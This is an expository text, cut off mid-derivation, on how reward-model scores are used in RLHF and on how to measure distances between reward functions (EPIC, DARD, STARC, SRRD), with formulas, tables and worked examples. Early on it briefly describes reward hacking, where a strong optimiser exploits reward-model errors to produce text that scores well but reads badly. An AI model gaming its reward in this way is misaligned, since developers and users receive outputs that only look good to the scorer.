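# Measuring the distance between reward models for language models

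## What a reward model's scores mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judgement, since people can't judge all the text that a model produces in training. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

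In the usual notation, x is a prompt, y is a response and r(x, y) is the score. The language model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. Here the action is a whole response, and given the prompt x, the policy π produces the response y with probability π(y | x).

Developers build most reward models by adding a small linear layer to the end of a trained language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or a fragment of one) into a single number, the score. This construction doesn't give the score a unit, a zero point or a maximum, so any meaning it has must come from the training data and from how developers use the score.

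### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-n. The policy produces n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then train the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations of rejection sampling have used 10 to 30 or more responses for each prompt.

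Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself, this process tends to end in text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and a strong optimiser will exploit its errors. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the reference policy π₀. They usually measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, it is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes a response than the reference policy does:

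KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

It equals zero when the two policies are identical. Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", though swapping π and π₀ changes the value, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The training objective is then to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π₀) ],

where the first average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, the second runs over prompts, and β > 0 sets the price of movement. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard proof that the best policy for this objective is

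π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally probable under the starting model, with scores of 3 and 0. With β = 1 the optimal policy gives the first response about 95 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.50. With β = 3 it does so about 73 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.11. No developer can compute this optimum for real text, where the possible responses are far too many to list, and training algorithms only approximate it. The formula still shows what the score is for: it tilts the starting model towards some responses and away from others.

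A third use is filtering data, where developers score a large pool of prompts and responses and keep the highest-scoring ones for training. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a language model built to evaluate other models' output, compares subsets selected by a reward model with random subsets of the same size, such as 20,000 examples each. The selection helped a great deal on some datasets and less on others.

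Filtering can work within prompts or across them, and the two give different results. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. One method keeps the best response to each prompt. The other keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall, which include two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scores only 0.6. The second method compares scores across prompts, and whether those scores are comparable depends on how the reward model learned them.

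### Learning from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. An annotator marks the better response in each pair and often also rates how much better it is, on a five-point or eight-point scale. Developers usually discard this rating and record only a chosen response, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻.

To get from these marks to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

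P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

Now add a quantity c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the score of every response to x. Such a quantity is a per-prompt offset. It drops out of the loss in one line:

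[ r(x, y⁺) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + c(x) ] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so the shift doesn't change it, however large the shift is and however irregularly it varies between prompts. More data of the same kind would not help, since every further pair also consists of two responses to one prompt. Restoring the strength of preference would not help either. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, using a larger margin where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but the shift still cancels in that difference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

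### A score of 3 and a score of 5

Suppose one prompt is a request for the boiling point of water at sea level, and another is a request for a two-line poem about rain. Annotators prefer the correct answer A to the wrong answer B, and the vivid poem D to the flat poem C. Compared with the first reward model below, the second scores every response to the boiling-point prompt 4 points higher and every response to the poem prompt 3 points lower.

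| Prompt | Response | First model | Offset c(x) | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | A (correct) | 3 | +4 | 7 |
| Boiling point | B (wrong) | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Poem | C (flat) | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Poem | D (vivid) | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The first model gives A a score of 3 and C a score of 5, even though A is the better response in its pair and C is the worse one in its pair. The second model gives A a 7 and C a 2. Both models fit the annotators' choices equally well, with a loss of 0.049 on the first pair and 0.313 on the second, so the preference data give no reason to trust one ordering of A and C over the other. Best-of-n picks A and D with either model. But a filter that keeps the two highest scores overall would keep both poems with the first model and both answers about water, including the wrong one, with the second.

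Real reward models give much higher average scores on some prompts than on others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, scored responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which the average human rating of helpfulness hardly differs between prompts. For six open reward models, they estimated that between 34 and 64 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts.

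Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran into the same problem in work on fairness. They wanted a language model to give equally good answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person described. If they compared the average scores of the two sets of answers, a gap could come from the reward model's level on each prompt, even if the answers were identical. The reward model they used scored an identical response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. They therefore scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, after exchanging the demographic words.

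The level of a raw score can still carry some information. On the original HelpSteer dataset, where ratings do vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the six models' average scores per prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. They also subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, and kept the top 30 percent of the pool. For all six models, this selected worse responses than raw scores did, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops were for models trained on pairs. One plausible reason is that a model scores every prompt with the same weights, so some of what it learns about good and bad responses carries over into the level. The Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to ensure this, so a developer who relies on the level has to check it for each model.

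### Learning from ratings

Developers can also train a reward model by regression. Annotators rate each response separately, say from 0 to 4, and the developer fits the model's score r to the rating h by minimising the squared error (r − h)². Adding the same constant to every score can change this loss. For example, if two responses are rated 3 and 1 and the model scores them 3 and 1, the loss is zero. Adding 5 to both scores raises the average squared error to 25 but leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged.

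For several responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts. With e for the error r − h on each response, and bars for averages over the responses to that prompt,

average of e² = average of (e − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, so an offset doesn't change it. The second compares the average score with the average rating, which pulls the offset towards the level of the annotators' ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test what the second part contributes. They trained otherwise identical models on HelpSteer with the full loss, without the second part, and with each prompt's average rating swapped for another prompt's. They then used each model to select 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, annotators had rated the responses selected using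 the full loss 0.118 points higher on average than those selected without the second part. But the model trained without the second part ordered slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly, 76.1 percent compared with 75.3 percent.

A good fit to ratings also limits the errors in ordering pairs, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a bound of this kind. But a model can order every pair correctly and still be far from every rating, as the example with the added 5 shows. Regression fixes the offset only to the extent that annotators use their scale consistently from prompt to prompt. According to Lambert, the common practice is still to train on comparisons.

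Reward models differ in the scale of their scores as well as the offset. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a measure of occupational bias, computed from raw scores, that was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another reward model. The paper attributes the gap to the models' different score scales and warns against comparing score differences between models.

### The problem of comparison

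A developer can directly test whether two reward models lead to the same behaviour by training a policy on each and comparing the results. This takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning needs at least the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, and the widely used algorithm PPO adds a fourth network. All of them run over thousands of batches or more. The results also hold only for the starting model and value of β used. The same difficulty arises when a developer wants to know how far a single reward model departs from what people prefer.

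Comparing raw scores takes little compute but can be badly misleading. The two models in the table agree on every preference, yet their scores across the four responses have a correlation of −0.41. The KL-penalised objective also has the same optimal policy for both, because the factor exp( c(x)/β ) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. The problem is therefore to determine, without training a policy on each, whether two reward models, or a reward model and the true preferences, would produce the same behaviour.

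One way to compare two reward functions is to remove the differences that do not matter and then measure the distance that remains. Reinforcement learning researchers have built several such measures, including EPIC and STARC, mostly for games and simulated robots rather than text. But measuring a distance this way requires scores from both functions, and for the true preferences a developer has only a finite set of comparisons.

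Held-out pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs, kept out of training, that the reward model orders as the annotators did. It depends only on which response in each pair scores higher, so offsets, units and the size of the score difference don't affect it. But the size of the difference matters for training. Suppose two reward models order a pair correctly, one with scores of 3 and 0 and the other with scores of 0.1 and 0. With β = 1 and two equally probable responses, the first leads to a policy that picks the better response 95 percent of the time, while the second leads to one that picks it 52 percent of the time.

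The remaining candidate is a benchmark score, usually a pairwise accuracy on a fixed public collection of prompts and responses. RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models, and many have followed. A shared collection lets developers compare models trained on different data, but its responses may look little like those that a particular policy will produce. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by held-out accuracy, by calibration (whether its predicted preference probabilities match observed frequencies) and by downstream behaviour. Zhao also warns that the harder developers optimise a policy against a reward model, the further the policy's responses may move from those on which anyone has checked the scores. This problem affects any comparison on a fixed set of text.

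## How reward distances work in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning developed their reward distances for tasks in which an agent takes many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Examples include moving a robot arm or getting a simulated ball through a maze. The formulas become much shorter for text, where a whole response counts as one action, but the reasons for them and the theorems about them come from tasks with many steps.

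### States, actions and returns

The agent's situation at one moment is the state s. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition. The environment's dynamics, written τ(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every transition, and the return is the discounted sum of these numbers along the agent's path:

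R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value. J(π) is the average return of policy π, and an optimal policy maximizes J.

Judging a reward function by training a policy on it takes compute, and the result can also be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that training can fail even when the reward function is right, and that a wrong reward function can pass the test. Suppose an agent can reach three places, and its user likes A best, then B, then C. A learned reward function that ranks A first but C above B still sends the agent to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

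### Potential shaping

An agent that receives a reward only at the goal tends to learn slowly, so designers often add small rewards for progress along the way. Careless additions can change which policy is best, for instance by making it profitable to walk in circles. Potential shaping avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. Over three steps, the discounted additions are

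[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The middle terms cancel. On a long path, a very high power of γ replaces γ³, so that term vanishes and leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so this remainder changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and that any other addition to the reward changes them in some environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if potential shaping and positive scaling can turn one into the other. When γ is below 1, this definition already covers adding the same constant c to every reward, which is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1).

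A useful distance should be zero between equivalent reward functions, even when their outputs differ. Such a distance, called a pseudometric, must still be symmetric, give zero between any object and itself, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The triangle inequality is useful when querying the true reward takes a lot of time or money. A developer can build a stand-in once and show that it is within 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward function at a distance of 0.10 from the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

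### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

Each distance in this family is computed in three steps. The first step canonicalises each reward function, replacing it with a standard form that shaping can't change. The second normalises the result, usually by dividing it by its size, so that scale doesn't affect the distance. The third measures how far apart the two normalised functions are.

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, needs a distribution over states and one over actions. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the first, and let A be an action drawn from the second. The canonical reward is

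C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

The table sets out what each term measures and what shaping by Φ adds to it, with m for the average potential.

| Term | What it measures | What shaping adds |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | The reward for this transition | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | The average reward on leaving s′, discounted | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
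| − E[R(s, A, S′)] | The average reward on leaving s | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S, A, S′)] | The average reward overall, discounted | γm − γ²m |

The additions in the right-hand column sum to zero. As a numerical example, suppose there are two states, a single action and a reward that is zero everywhere. Shaping the reward with potentials of 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, and γ = 0.9, gives 9 for moving from state 1 to state 2, −10 for moving back, 0 for staying in state 1 and −1 for staying in state 2. If both states are equally likely, the canonical reward for moving from 1 to 2 is 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, as it was before the shaping.

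EPIC does the other two steps together. It computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A more direct way to compare two reward functions is to search all the functions equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second. Gleave and colleagues tried this with gradient descent on a simple task in which an agent moves along a line. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours, and the search gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, which should be zero. EPIC put the same pair within 0.001 of each other, and a rough version of its calculations took 17 seconds. Correlating the returns of whole episodes also failed on this pair, giving a distance of 0.56.

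EPIC is designed not to use the environment's dynamics. In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. Their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the two makes it worth losing 1 point on a detour to stay clear of a cliff with a 4-point penalty, and the other does not. Someone who tested them only by training on the grid without slipping would have concluded that they were equivalent.

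### From distance to regret

A small distance is only useful if it limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. Regret measures that damage: it is the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for one reward function when another is correct. For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues proved that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16·K·‖R_A‖₂·D / (1 − γ).

Here π_A and π_B are optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B, J_A is the return under R_A, ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of R_A, and D is the EPIC distance. The constant K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as probable under either optimal policy as under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not hold.

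The bound shows that regret must shrink to zero along with the distance in any environment where K is finite, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the smallest possible value, a distance of 0.01 still allows regret of 16 times the size of the reward. The distance also gives no lower bound on regret. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same under a reward that depends only on the states, so two very different rewards of this kind produce no regret.

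Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts anything in practice using PointMaze, a simulated task where a ball must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from synthetic data. "Regress" fits the true rewards directly, and "Pref" learns from comparisons between paths. The other two use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy called the generator. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other also depends on the action. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward and averaged the true returns over nine runs. The test maze has its wall in a different place. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

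| Reward function | EPIC distance from the truth | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regress | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

These distances use transitions from an agent that moves at random. With transitions from an expert, or from a mixture of the two, the four learned rewards kept the same order and each distance changed by less than a factor of two. However, a reward built to defeat the method had a small distance to the true reward on two of the three coverage distributions.

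The distance separates good rewards from bad ones here, but four learned rewards in two clusters can't show much more than that. The distance is not a reliable guide for choosing between Regress and Pref, since Pref is further from the true reward but did better in the test maze, where it even beat the true reward. The AIRL generator policies earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward, so a developer who looked only at the generators would have approved both AIRL rewards. Those rewards were apparently adequate on the transitions that the generators made but misleading on those that a new policy tries while it learns.

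### Impossible transitions

Because EPIC does not take the environment's dynamics into account, it uses rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Its canonicalisation pairs every state with states drawn at random, so it may need the reward for a robot that is in the kitchen at one moment and the bedroom at the next. A hand-written reward function may give a sensible number for this, but a learned one was not trained on such transitions, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

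Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid these queries. It uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could actually follow:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the distance is again the Pearson distance between the results. The final term still pairs S′ with a state that may not be able to follow it, but the two are usually close together.

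They tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. One of the rewards, Feasibility, was made by hand. It equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. Two others were learned by regression, one from ordinary transitions and one from transitions with randomly shuffled actions and next states, like those on which EPIC evaluates rewards. A fourth was learned from preferences. The table gives distances from the true reward under random actions. A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4.

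| Reward function | DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression on exchanged transitions | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. EPIC does well on the regression reward trained on exchanged transitions, which is good evidence that impossible transitions cause the error. The results were similar in the second task, in which an agent crosses a field of bouncing balls. EPIC gave a distance from the true reward of 0.690 for the ordinary regression reward and 0.014 for the one trained on exchanged transitions, yet policies trained on the two earned about the same. However, Wulfe and colleagues had chosen the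 input features for this task so that impossible transitions would cause errors.

DARD puts the learned rewards in a better order, but the size of a distance is a poor guide to the difference in return. In Reacher, the distances for a reward that works and one that fails differ by only 0.014. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay the same after training, and it needs a model of them. A learned model worked nearly as well as the simulator in most of the tests. Wulfe and colleagues found another limitation in PointMaze. When all the transitions near a state earn almost the same reward, subtracting local averages leaves DARD comparing mostly noise.

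### STARC metrics

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes every difference that is irrelevant in a given environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one state and 0 for the other gives the same average as a reward of 5 for both, so an agent that maximises its average return will treat the two reward schemes alike. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average for any state and action, and it also covers any change to the reward for impossible transitions. Within one environment, two reward functions rank all policies by average return in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

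Training rarely reaches the optimal policy, so how a reward function orders all policies matters more than which one it ranks first. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a class of distances called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each metric applies a linear canonicalisation function c, which gives two reward functions the same form exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. For each reward function R, the metric then divides c(R) by its norm, a measure of its size, unless c(R) is zero everywhere. The distance between the two resulting rewards can be any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

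Their main example of a canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its average return from state s onwards. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

with S′ drawn from the environment's dynamics after s and a. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the changes in the two V terms cancel the addition to R. The result measures how much better it is to take action a in state s, and follow π from then on, than to follow π from the start. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this quantity the advantage of the action.

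Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by two properties. It is sound if some constant U exists such that, whenever R₂ gives policy π₂ at least as high a return as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the loss under R₁ when an agent moves from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ approves. The bracket is the full range of returns available under R₁, from the worst policy to the best. So in a sound metric a small distance guarantees that the loss is a small part of what was at stake. Completeness is the converse. It requires a constant L such that for any two rewards some pair of policies exists, with π₂ again at least as good under R₂, whose loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then always means that a large loss is possible. (A further condition puts two rewards at distance zero if neither distinguishes between any policies.)

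All STARC metrics have both properties, for a geometric reason. A policy can be represented as a list of how often it makes each transition, with later visits discounted. Its average return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these lists, and a policy's return is higher the further its list lies in that direction. The possible loss from following the wrong reward function grows with the angle between the two directions, and every STARC metric equals this angle up to constant factors.

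Any two distances that are both sound and complete must agree up to constants. Let W be the largest possible loss as a share of the range. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then L₁·d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂·d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. That holds for the form of the guarantee, but the distances can still differ greatly in practice. For example, if one distance is always between a tenth and ten times the other, the two can still disagree about which of two reward models is closer to the true reward.

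### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC has a proven regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it is not sound in any environment. Both results hold because EPIC's bound measures regret relative to the size of the reward function, ‖R‖₂, while soundness measures it relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. A reward function can be very large while almost none of it depends on what the agent does, so regret that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ can be large relative to that range.

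EPIC can assign a small distance to two reward functions that favour opposite policies. In one example, a fair coin picks the next state, heads or tails, whatever the agent does, and the agent chooses between two actions, left and right. Both reward functions give +100 when the coin lands heads and −100 when it lands tails. R₁ also gives +1 for left and −1 for right, and R₂ does the reverse. The agent can't influence the coin, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁. But EPIC's canonicalisation leaves the coin rewards in place, and with states and actions all equally likely, the correlation between the two reward functions is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. Raising the coin rewards from 100 to 10,000 reduces the distance to 0.0001, though the best policies are still opposites. VAL averages over the coin and leaves only the rewards for left and right, so the distance between the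 two reward functions is the maximum possible.

EPIC is not complete either. Skalse and colleagues consider two reward functions that give a reward only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the next state is s₁ and a small amount ε if it is s₂, and the second swaps these values. In any environment, the two functions rank policies identically, by how often they take that action in that state (or all equal, if the action leads to neither s₁ nor s₂), but the EPIC distance between the functions is above zero.

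For a developer, loss relative to the achievable range seems a better standard than absolute loss, which depends on an arbitrary scale. But STARC metrics depend on the dynamics, so they must be recalculated when the environment changes, while EPIC's bound also covers unseen environments. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because VAL only requires the ability to sample from the environment. They are more tentative in criticizing DARD, which has no proven regret bound and can still be affected by rewards for impossible transitions through its final term. In their three-state example, two rewards are zero on every possible transition, but DARD assigns them a positive distance.

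### Tests in random environments and with a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues tested whether these properties matter in practice, using randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. They compared 223 measures, mostly combinations of a canonicalisation, a norm for normalising and a norm for measuring the distance, on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two rewards drawn at random are almost always unrelated, so they also mixed each pair in 16 steps to obtain closer ones. They computed each measure's correlation with regret, counting only optimal policies and expressing the loss as a share of the available range.

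| Canonicalisation | Standard version | Without normalisation | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.122 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.125 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.123 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.146 | 0.873 |

The standard version uses the ordinary Euclidean norm for both normalising and measuring, as EPIC does. VAL was better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, but the choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonicalisation. The best version of DARD slightly outperformed the standard version of VAL. The best measure overall isn't a STARC metric, because it doesn't average over next states. Its distance norm weights each transition by its probability, which Skalse and colleagues suggest has much the same effect as averaging. Among the normalised versions of VAL,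 which all have the same guarantee up to constants, the correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873.

The set-up also suited VAL, which discards impossible transitions and averages over the rest. The random rewards had an independent value for each next state, and each action could realistically lead to only about five of the 32 states, so VAL had a lot of variation to remove. It would have less room to improve on EPIC if rewards hardly depended on the next state.

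Reward distances can be calculated exactly in small environments but have to be estimated for a robot arm with continuous positions. Skalse and colleagues used VAL with Euclidean norms to compare four rewards with the true reward in Reacher. This distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, and is about 1.41 for unrelated rewards. The estimate was 0.90 instead of 0 for a reward that differed from the true reward only by potential shaping. It was 1.26 for a reward that added a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

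The order is as expected, and that may be enough for ranking rewards. But the estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards is what a pair with a correlation of about 0.60 would have. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. That would not explain why the distance to the opposite reward fell short of 2. Independent errors in the two canonicalised rewards would make any pair look less related than it is, which would pull both distances towards 1.41. Whatever the cause, a developer couldn't use such an estimate to decide whether two rewards are equivalent.

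### Missing transitions

The formulas all contain averages, which a developer has to estimate from the available transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers the case in which most transitions are missing. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A developer who has only recorded rewards, and no reward function to query, cannot look up the rewards for the others.

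An example with eight states shows how missing transitions affect EPIC. Every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping from random potentials, so the correct canonical reward is always 0. Over 1,000 simulations with all transitions present, EPIC's estimate did not vary. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77 percent missing. The estimate divides each sum by the number of transitions that should be present, so when some are missing, the averages are wrong and the potentials no longer cancel.

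Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), starts from averages over next states that do follow in the data. Taken alone, these averages leave some potentials behind, and SRRD adds four more terms to remove them:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ].

S₁ stands for the states that follow s′, and S₂ for the states that follow s. S₃ stands for all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ for the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ stand for the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. Each potential now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the terms that pair S₃ with S₆ and S₄ with S₅ use transitions that may be missing from the data. Some of these transitions are still present, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

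Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the regret approaches zero as the SRRD distance does. They also report that SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD when transitions were sparse, in tests including grids, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. They also inferred reward functions from agents' behaviour and used SRRD to identify which agent had produced it. For large samples, SRRD takes about as much computation as DARD and more than EPIC.

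They exclude VAL from their approach because it takes too much computation. VAL needs the value function V, and estimating V in a large environment means training a neural network step by step, which is close to the policy training that these distances were supposed to replace. With VAL, the developer can choose an easy policy and keep it fixed, which takes less computation than searching for the best policy but still much more than averaging a sample of rewards. The Reacher result also shows how large the error can be when V is only approximate.

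## Deciding which differences between two reward models to ignore

A reward distance needs a rule for which reward models to treat as equivalent. For text, potential shaping suggests ignoring per-prompt offsets, because when a whole response counts as one action, the episode ends after a single step and shaping can only add −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. But developers also use scores for best-of-n and for filtering data, and the changes that don't affect the result differ from one use to another. In the table, an increasing transformation is any change that keeps the higher of two scores higher, and all scale factors are positive.

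| Use of the scores | Changes that make no difference | A change that can make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Reversing the order of two responses |
| KL-penalised training, same β for every reward model | A separate offset for each prompt | Doubling every score |
| KL-penalised training, β tuned for each reward model | Offsets, and one scale factor for all prompts | A different scale factor for each prompt |
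| Training on scores standardised within each prompt (GRPO) | A separate offset and scale factor for each prompt | Raising only the highest score |
| Best-of-n on the average of several reward models | A separate offset for each model and prompt | Doubling one model's scores |
| Best-of-n on the minimum of several reward models | An offset that all the models share | An offset for one model only |
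| Keeping the highest scores across prompts | One increasing transformation for all prompts | An offset for one prompt only |

### Uses within one prompt

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it makes the same choice from scores of 0, 1 and 2 as from scores of 0, 1 and 4. The size of the scores also doesn't affect how far the output can move from the starting model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence between the output distribution and the starting model. For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 for any reward model.

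KL-penalised training also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a second reward model gives scores r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + c(x), with a > 0. The optimal policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(r′/β), so

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r′(x, y)/β ) = π₀(y | x) · exp( c(x)/β ) · exp( r(x, y)/(β/a) ).

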